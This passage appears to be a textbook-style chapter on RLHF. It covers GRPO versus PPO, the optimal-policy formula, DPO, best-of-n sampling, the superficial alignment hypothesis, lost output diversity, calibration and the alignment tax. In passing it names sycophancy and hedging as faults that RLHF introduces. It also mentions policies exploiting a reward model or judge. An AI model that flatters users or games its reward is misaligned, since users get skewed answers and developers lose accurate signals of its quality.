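Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Four answers scoring 1, 2, 2 and 3 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update then uses PPO's clipped expression. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard version puts the KL penalty directly in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

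Subtracting the group's mean suits reward models in one respect, because their scores are meaningful only for comparing answers to the same prompt. The subtraction removes any constant that the prompt adds to all of those scores, a constant that PPO's critic has to learn.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a bad sentence in a good answer becomes more likely along with the rest. Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate trivial differences. Two answers scoring 2.00 and 2.02 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 4. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division for this reason. This exaggeration is probably worse in RLHF than in training on right-or-wrong answers, because a reward model almost never gives two answers the same score.

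DeepSeek used GRPO to train its V3 model, including on open-ended requests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that this brought the model closer to human preferences and improved its benchmark results, especially where there was little SFT data.

### Scale AI's comparison of PPO and GRPO

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs at the data company Scale AI, 96 of them with language models. The rest used simulated control tasks, which need so little compute that they can be repeated many times. Both methods had the same starting policy, update rule and number of attempts per update, and differed mainly in how they estimated advantages. Some versions of PPO relied heavily on the critic, and others relied on it lightly.

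| Task | Attempts per update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems, 3-billion-parameter model | 4 and 16 | Best PPO version ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points |
| Maths problems, 3-billion-parameter model | 1,024 and 4,096 | GRPO ahead of or level with every PPO version |
| Computer terminal tasks, 4-billion-parameter model | 128 and 512 | Both PPO versions ahead, by up to 5.9 points |
| Computer terminal tasks, 4-billion-parameter model | 2,048 | All level, within 0.6 points |

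The explanation is a trade-off between noise and bias. A critic makes the estimated direction of improvement less noisy, but its mistakes also tilt that direction. Averaging over more attempts removes noise and leaves the tilt. Wei and colleagues approximate how well an update lines up with the true direction (1 is perfect) by

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu / B}}$$

where $B$ is the number of attempts, $\nu$ measures the noise and $c$ is the alignment that remains after the noise has averaged out. To take invented numbers, let PPO have $c = 0.80$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 attempts, PPO scores 0.57 and GRPO 0.29. With 10,000 attempts, GRPO is ahead by 0.91 to 0.80. The lines cross at about 2,100. In the control tasks, where the true direction could be estimated from about two million attempts, the formula fitted the measurements closely.

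The formula also suggests that PPO should perform better when it relies only lightly on the critic, and it did. GRPO beat the version of PPO that relied heavily on the critic in six of seven settings, but it beat the lightly reliant versions in only six of sixteen comparisons. On longer and more complex tasks, which are noisier, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up with PPO.

PPO was the better choice for small compute budgets. In the terminal tasks, one PPO version with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched both PPO versions with 18–29% less compute because it had no critic to train.

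These rewards came from correct answers, passed tests or simulator scores, not human preferences, so applying the results to RLHF takes some guesswork. PPO's critic was also given the reference solution to each maths problem or the hidden tests for each terminal task. A chatbot's critic has no equivalent in RLHF and is probably less accurate. Most chatbot answers are also short and written in one go, which makes them more like the maths problems, where GRPO had caught up with the lightly reliant versions by 256 to 1,024 attempts. Ziegler and colleagues' RLHF runs used batches of 512 and 1,024. At that size, the choice between PPO and GRPO probably matters less than the quality of the reward model.

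### The optimal policy

PPO and GRPO are both ways of searching for a policy whose formula is already known. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation, which builds on earlier work. For one prompt, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

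The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, gives one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

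The table applies this to a prompt with only three possible answers.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 70% | 40% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Less common | 1 | 25% | 39% | 35% | under 0.1% |
| Rare | 2 | 5% | 21% | 52% | over 99.9% |

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show that a rare answer overtakes a common one when its lead in reward, divided by $\beta$, exceeds the natural logarithm of the ratio of the common answer's starting probability to its own. Here the common answer starts 14 times as likely, the log of 14 is 2.64, and the rare answer's lead is 2, so it overtakes once $\beta$ falls below 0.76. A small change in $\beta$ or in the reward can therefore produce what looks like a sudden change in behaviour. An answer with zero probability under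 the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, which matters for whether RLHF can add abilities.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* interprets the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior belief about what a good answer looks like, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the updated belief. On this interpretation, the KL penalty helps define the optimal policy and is more than a safety device added to reward maximisation.

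The formula can't simply replace training, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Ziegler and colleagues' story continuations were 24 tokens long, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there were about 10¹¹³ possible continuations.

### DPO: learning from comparisons directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the sum with a little algebra. Solving the formula for the reward gives

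$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any policy can therefore be read as the optimal policy for some reward, and one can calculate that reward from the policy's own probabilities, apart from the term with $Z(x)$. That term is the same for all answers to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so it cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

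$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)$$

Here $g_w$ is the log ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for the preferred answer, and $g_l$ is the same log ratio for the rejected answer.

Training now resembles SFT. It needs only a fixed set of comparisons and the reference model's probabilities for the responses in them, without a separate reward model, a critic or sampling.

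At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69, the value for a coin toss. Suppose that training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the scaled difference is 0.5, the implied chance that a person would choose the preferred answer is 62%, and the loss is 0.47. The pair's weight in the next update has dropped from 0.50 to 0.38, and it keeps shrinking as the gap between the answers widens. This weighting is important because when Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones without it, the resulting model answered a request for a summary with the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

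DPO did well in the DPO paper's tests, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary to the human-written one about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. People who compared the two methods' summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

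The comparison with PPO was less thorough for dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues tested a publicly available PPO model but found no setting at which it beat its base model, which suggests a poor PPO run more than a weakness of PPO itself. They then compared DPO with a substitute for PPO. The results show that DPO can match a reasonable PPO run on a small model, but not whether it can match a carefully tuned one on a large model.

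DPO may fall short because its loss depends only on the gap between two answers, so the loss can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, if the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, while PPO and GRPO score the policy's current ones. Fresh answers seem to matter more for harder tasks. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model on human comparisons of its latest Reddit summaries, collected throughout training, and another on comparisons of the original model's summaries only. Labellers preferred the first model's summaries 71% of the time. For simple style tasks, collecting new comparisons made no difference.

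### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have the SFT model write $n$ answers to a request, score them with the reward model, and show the user only the highest-scoring one. This requires no further training. With a perfect scorer, the success rate on problems with a right answer would equal pass@n.

The method has its own KL distance from the reference model, and a short calculation gives it. Rank all the answers the model might write by score, and let $u$ be the share that an answer beats. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$, so

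$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. With this small shift, the user gets an answer that the reward model scores above 94% of what the language model would write, instead of an average one. The formula assumes that no two answers tie, so the true distance is smaller if the language model often repeats itself.

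The distance from the SFT model grows very slowly with the number of samples, reaching 3.9 nats at 128. Rafailov and colleagues trained PPO policies with target distances of 3 to 12 nats, and best-of-n would need about 440,000 samples per request to reach 12. This makes best-of-n fairly safe, since it can't drift into gibberish that the SFT model would practically never write. They also used it in place of PPO for dialogue, where improvement levelled off at about 128 samples and DPO did about as well. But best-of-n has to generate n answers for every request, whereas a trained policy generates one. Developers can avoid this by fine-tuning the model on the winning answers.

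### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

Public recipes show only part of current practice. Chang and colleagues complain that, with a few exceptions, developers still disclose little about their recipes, and least about the details another team would need.

Among open-source developers, GRPO has largely replaced PPO since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to Wei and colleagues, these developers cite lower memory use, simpler code and the unreliable predictions of critics. Two recent methods, VAPO and SAO, have brought the critic back, with strong reported results at batch sizes of 512 and 128 attempts. Wei and colleagues also found that a critic can help on long tasks at those sizes. A critic is most appealing when each attempt takes a lot of computation to generate. In Wei and colleagues' terminal runs, generating attempts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time, so it can be worth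 using more computation to learn from each one. That argument is weaker for RLHF on ordinary chat, where an attempt is a single reply.

The update rule has changed as well. Large training runs often sample answers with separate software, and sometimes from a slightly outdated copy of the policy, so a token's probability can differ between sampling and training. Wei and colleagues follow several recent recipes in ignoring a token when the ratio of the two probabilities falls outside a set range, in their case 0.5 to 5. Their objective also has no KL penalty against a reference model. Omitting the penalty is easier to justify when a program checks the answers than when a reward model scores them.

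DPO is still a good choice for a team with good comparison data and little compute, because it avoids the sampling that takes most of the compute in the other methods. Best-of-n is useful for testing a reward model before starting a training run.

RLHF has become one stage among many. Amazon's 2026 Rufus-Air recipe has eight stages: SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages of training with tools, and finally RLHF. Chang and colleagues ordered them mainly by how easily the policy could exploit the reward. Instruction following came early, even though a language model judged the answers, because the policy already behaved nearly as desired and had little room to exploit the judge. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers to difficult requests. On the test's creative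 writing prompts, the win rate rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, still below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, the original developer's post-trained version of the same base model.

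## What changes in the model's answers

The InstructGPT experiments help show what RLHF changes because they compared models of the same size and design before and after training. Ouyang and colleagues trained three versions, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, each starting from the GPT-3 model of that size. They used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for the reward model.

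### InstructGPT against GPT-3

In the main test, labellers compared answers to prompts from customers who had not contributed to the training data. Writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts OpenAI collected, and classification and question answering only about 18%.

Labellers compared the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with GPT-3 given only the customer's prompt, and with GPT-3 given a prefix containing examples as well. Two researchers had each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team used the one with the highest reward-model score. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time. These are leads of 1.73 and 0.90 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, so the prefix closed about half of the gap without any further training.

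Labellers who had not produced any of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. The test prompts came from people already using early InstructGPT models, but results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

OpenAI also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues think these models did worse because the public collections favour tasks that are easy to grade automatically, which customers seldom asked for.

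Training the largest model with SFT and PPO took 1.8% as much compute as pre-training GPT-3, consistent with OpenAI's figure of "less than 2%". SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO took 60, compared with 3,640 for pre-training. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day.)

### Why labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model

To rank the models, labellers compared each one's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. The smallest InstructGPT did better in these comparisons than the largest GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the prefix. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment at the time than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

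Labellers saw one answer from each model, and GPT-3 often lost because it hadn't attempted the task, just as it responded to the moon-landing request with more requests. So the comparison doesn't show that the small model could solve problems that the large one couldn't.

Another example is a question about what a list does in a short piece of code. GPT-3's printed reply is a set of multiple-choice options, but GPT-3 answered the question in about half of its attempts. At that rate, five attempts would include at least one answer about 97% of the time. A labeller who sees only one attempt would still mark GPT-3 down about half the time.

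Ouyang and colleagues did not compare the models over many attempts, but their results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, give reason to doubt that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model had gained new abilities. It did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3.

### Truthfulness, toxicity and hedging

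InstructGPT was more reliable than GPT-3 in some ways. On tasks such as summarising a given text, it made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, except for the smallest model.

The results on toxicity were more mixed. When the prompt asked for a respectful reply, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Two tests of social bias showed no improvement. These results suggest that the model had mainly learned to follow instructions, whatever they were. During training, labellers had put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm. Later developers have often changed that priority by training models to refuse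 harmful requests.

Some new faults probably came from the labellers' instructions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many factors to predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused such hedging by telling labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. Sycophancy, a more serious fault, has a similar origin. RLHF also lowered some benchmark scores.

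### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

If a prompt could close half the gap, a small amount of training might close the rest. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA* by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples, with no RLHF. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing dataset. The requests varied widely, but the replies all had the style of a helpful assistant.

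Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Against the April 2023 versions of Google's Bard, Claude and GPT-4, the figures were 58%, 46% and 43%. LIMA also beat a model trained from the same base on 52,000 lower-quality examples.

Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

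The experiment supports the hypothesis less strongly than it first appears to. LIMA and DaVinci003 had different base models, so some of LIMA's lead may come from better pre-training. Ties count in LIMA's favour, and GPT-4's answer was still strictly better 57% of the time. Most test prompts asked for advice, explanations or creative writing, where style matters a lot. The result shows that a thousand good examples can produce a pleasing assistant, but it gives little evidence about harder tasks.

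### Token probabilities before and after tuning

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a tuned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, with its base model token by token. They had the tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice.

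The base model ranked the RLHF-tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Thank", "Remember" and "sorry". Facts that answered the question mostly appeared where the two models agreed. The models also agreed more often later in the answer. Two other pairs, in which the tuned model had SFT but not RLHF, showed a similar pattern.

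These percentages make the change look smaller than it is. The base model always continued an answer that the tuned model had begun, and the two differ most at the opening. In a 200-token answer, a rate of 7.8% still means about 16 tokens that the base model would be unlikely to choose, and one of them can turn a reply into a refusal. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers changes the model even less by a similar measure. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found almost no change in token probabilities at more than 83% of positions after one such method and more than 98% after another. Yet recent reasoning models are built with this kind of training, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much a model has gained.

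Lin and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing, because it tested whether a base model could produce good answers without tuning. Their method, URIAL, places a 1,011-token prompt before the user's request, containing a general description of a helpful assistant and three example exchanges. They wrote the example replies in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT graded answers to 200 harmful ones.

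| Base model | Plain template | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral-7b | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

Each score is an average over six qualities, each rated from 1 to 5. Style accounts for much of the gain, since ordinary examples in a plain style raised Llama-2-7b's score only to 3.18. The prompt alone also improved safety, raising Llama-2-70b's score on harmful requests from 1.50 to 4.96.

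The test was too easy to settle the matter, however. GPT-4 scored only 4.80, so a base model with a good prompt came within 0.06 points of the strongest model of the time, even though GPT-4 was clearly more capable. Lin and colleagues found that the open models, including those with URIAL, were still weak at coding and mathematics, and said that such tasks might still need tuning.

### Tests with right answers

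Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, repeated the LIMA recipe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model. They trained a second copy on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The copy trained on LIMA's data solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the copy trained on GSM8K solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred those of the less accurate LIMA-trained copy 84.4% of the time and those of the GSM8K-trained copy 0.24% of the time.

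They also sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling as more examples were added. A few examples are therefore not enough to reach a model's best performance. This doesn't prove that the training created a new ability, because the study measured only pass@1.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) changed only the last layer of a base model. That was enough to reproduce a tuned model's safety and avoidance of toxic text, but not its results on GSM8K or TruthfulQA.

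Part of this dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the word with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

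Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights and $P_\theta$ a program with access to them. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all compressed. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the measured lengths are upper limits on it.

Some of these programs are extremely short. The three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help, and a program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. That weakens the argument from GSM8K against the hypothesis, since a model can hardly learn arithmetic from so few bytes. It also shows that a little information can change behaviour a great deal. The rankings behind InstructGPT contain at most about 76 kilobytes of information, even if every ranking covered nine answers.

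The base Olmo3-7B model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, whereas after post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that pre-training makes high performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

That can't be quite the whole explanation, because post-training also raised the best score. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best result on GSM8K rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. The post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the increase, and the researchers may have missed better programs for the base model. Post-training here also covers much more than RLHF, so the increase can't be credited to learning from preferences.

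Formatting can matter a good deal even when a program checks the answers. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO and found that the internal features that became more active were mostly those for step breaks, operators and answer markers. Artificially strengthening these features in the original model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2% under a grader that required the right format, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy with formatting ignored changed much less, although a further 2,000 training steps raised it from 30.0% to 40.8%.

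### Loss of variety

A more reliable style makes a model's answers less varied, because a model that gives the preferred kind of answer more often gives other kinds less often. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured both the quality and the variety of answers from models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, using GPT-4 to judge quality.

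RLHF produced better summaries than SFT, both on the Reddit posts used to train the two models and on news articles, which were new to them. Its lead was no larger on the news articles, so it was no more robust than SFT to the change in text. RLHF's advantage was clearest on instructions with several steps that build on each other, where its performance fell much less than SFT's.

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, both in wording and in meaning, though a test for logical contradictions showed no real difference between the models. Even its summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. On the instruction-following task, the researchers saw no meaningful difference in variety, but they suspected that their measures did not suit long answers.

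A stronger KL penalty lowered both the variety and the quality of the model's answers. The formula for the optimal policy predicts that a stronger penalty should preserve variety, so the training runs may have ended some way from that optimum.

Some narrowing would happen even with perfect optimisation. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour the answers that a base model finds more likely, even among equally correct ones. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 80% of the time and an equally good one 20% of the time, and 53.5% of people prefer the more common answer. The difference in reward is only 0.14. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the common answer by $e^{1.4}$, or about 4, and gives that answer 94% of the time.

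Preference training is not always the main cause of lost variety, though. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of post-training, sampling 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows the change in how varied the answers are in meaning, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

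| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety while imitating about 2.3 million solutions from two other models, so DPO had little left to remove. The SFT data for Instruct came from more sources, and DPO then had a larger effect. None of these models went through RLHF with a reward model, so the comparison with Kirk and colleagues is indirect, but it shows that the data can matter as much as the method.

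The loss of variety is easiest to see in fiction. Karouzos and colleagues scored how many distinct stories each model produced in 16 samples. The base model scored 6.9 and the Think and Instruct versions about 2.6. A language model acting as judge preferred the tuned versions' stories more than 97% of the time, but a reader who asks for several will get much the same story again. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in such stories to preference data rather than pre-training text.

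For problems with right answers, some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by measuring variety among correct answers only. On one coding test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On mathematics, 57–64% remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83% did.

Post-training affects how much a user gains from asking the same question more than once. On GSM8K, the base model solved 56% of the problems on a single attempt and the Think version solved 93%, but all the models, including the base model, solved 94–97% within 16 attempts. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think version's by 0.4. Post-training had mostly made the model reliably give correct answers that the base model already gave some of the time.

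Narrowing is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models' answers vary too little for a given task and others' too much, and that SFT on suitable data can correct either problem. Karouzos and colleagues recommend taking SFT examples from more than two teacher models. They doubt that changes made when the model answers are enough, because turning off the Think version's reasoning did not restore variety on most tasks. But that was only one such change. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that a different way of sampling from tuned models made stories more varied and better, though it worked less well for Llama 3.1 8B.

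## Test scores before and after RLHF

People clearly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but that doesn't show whether RLHF changed how many questions a model gets right. The most direct way to find out is to give a model the same test before and after RLHF. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, its leading model at the time, and published the results in an appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

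### GPT-4's exams

OpenAI tested GPT-4's base model and RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The exams included the US law school admission test, many of the Advanced Placement exams for American secondary-school students, two mathematics competitions, a medical self-assessment and three theory tests for sommeliers. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams comes mainly from pre-training and that RLHF does not significantly affect it.

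Individually, 13 scores rose and 15 fell. The table shows some of the largest changes and the exam with the most questions.

| Exam | Questions | Base model | RLHF model | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics competition) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +3 |
| Chemistry olympiad, local round | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% | +7 |
| GRE, quantitative part | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +4 |
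| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | −4 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |
| Medical self-assessment | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −34 |

Most of the changes on individual exams are too small to interpret. The 13-point drop in microeconomics, for example, is a difference of only four questions. The medical exam has enough questions to suggest a real loss, but the RLHF model correctly answered 23 more of the 979 questions on the three sommelier tests than the base model did. When each question is weighted equally, rather than each exam, the base model scores 78.0% and the RLHF model 77.8%.

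The average change of 0.3 points has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, because the changes vary so much from exam to exam. These results are compatible with a true gain or loss of two points, but not with a gain of ten.

In OpenAI's multiple-choice exams, each prompt began with several solved questions and their explanations. The model then wrote an explanation for the new question and chose an answer. The examples showed the base model what kind of text to produce, which is much of what RLHF does for a user who types a question without examples. The test therefore largely removed this advantage of RLHF, and the two models scored almost the same. OpenAI didn't compare them on essays and other free-response questions, because the RLHF model's skill at following instructions would probably have given it an advantage.

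This is good evidence about one model's knowledge and short reasoning, but weaker evidence about programming or long pieces of work, which multiple-choice questions do not test. It also cannot show whether RLHF enabled the model to solve any problem it couldn't solve before, because OpenAI did not compare success over many attempts.

Scores did rise a lot on one test, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, but the RLHF model was much better. A model trained to predict web text can be expected to give popular misconceptions a high probability, because they are common in that text. OpenAI had not checked whether its RLHF data contained any of the test's questions.

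### Calibration

RLHF did damage GPT-4's calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability should be correct. OpenAI tested this on part of MMLU by grouping the answer options by the probability the model had given them and checking how often the options in each group were right. The base model was highly calibrated, and the RLHF model was significantly worse.

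OpenAI doesn't explain the result, but the two training objectives suggest a reason. In pre-training, a model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each answer is right. Suppose that A is the right answer to 70% of some type of question. A model that always gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that always gives A 0.95 has an average loss of 0.93.

RLHF's reward has no such property, because the reward model scores only the answer, not how likely the policy was to give it. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 60%, and A's reward is 0.2 higher than that of every other option. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 92%. If A is right 60% of the time, the model is now badly overconfident. Its exam score doesn't change, because A was already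 its first choice.

The calibration result is consistent with the flat exam average. The loss of calibration matters most to developers who use a model's probabilities to decide which answers a person should check.

### The alignment tax on InstructGPT

InstructGPT had done worse on standard tests a year earlier. When Ouyang and colleagues trained it with PPO alone, it fell behind GPT-3 on several public benchmarks:

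- SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage
- DROP, a similar test that also needs counting and arithmetic
- HellaSwag, where it picks the most sensible continuation of a text
- translation from French to English

Researchers call a drop in test scores after RLHF an alignment tax. They worried that a high tax would give people a reason to use models that are more capable but less well aligned.

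Raising the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ cut the reward significantly and didn't fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuAD. Measuring the KL divergence from GPT-3 instead of from the SFT model made little difference.

What worked better was to continue some pre-training during RLHF, through the third term in InstructGPT's objective,

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

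which rewards the policy for predicting passages $x$ from GPT-3's original training data. For each small batch, the team computed one update from PPO and one from ordinary next-token prediction, multiplied the second by $\gamma = 27.8$, and applied the sum. They used eight passages for every answer the policy sampled, or about two million passages over the whole run. They also mixed 10% pre-training data into the SFT stage that came before.

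Mixing pretraining updates into RLHF reduced the drops in score on all the datasets, and InstructGPT even scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still scored lower than GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labellers liked the answers about as much as before, so the change kept most of the benefit of RLHF.

The KL penalty probably failed because it compares the two models only on answers to the training prompts. It does little to protect skills that customers' prompts rarely require, whereas predicting pre-training text requires a much wider range.

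Some of the tax may also have come from the format of the answers. OpenAI cut off every answer at the first line break and, on DROP, scored its overlap with a short reference answer such as "25 to 44". A model that has learned to reply in full, friendly sentences can lose points this way even when it is right. Ouyang and colleagues don't separate this effect from a real loss of skill.

### Small and large models

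Research at Anthropic suggests that larger models lose less performance from alignment. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports that the benefits of modest interventions such as prompting grew with model size, and that these interventions did not reduce large models' performance.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to models of up to 52 billion parameters. Unlike OpenAI, they mixed in no pre-training data during RLHF. They averaged scores over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. When the prompt contained only the question, RLHF severely lowered the small models' scores but raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. When the prompt also contained solved examples, the large models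 did about as well as before RLHF.

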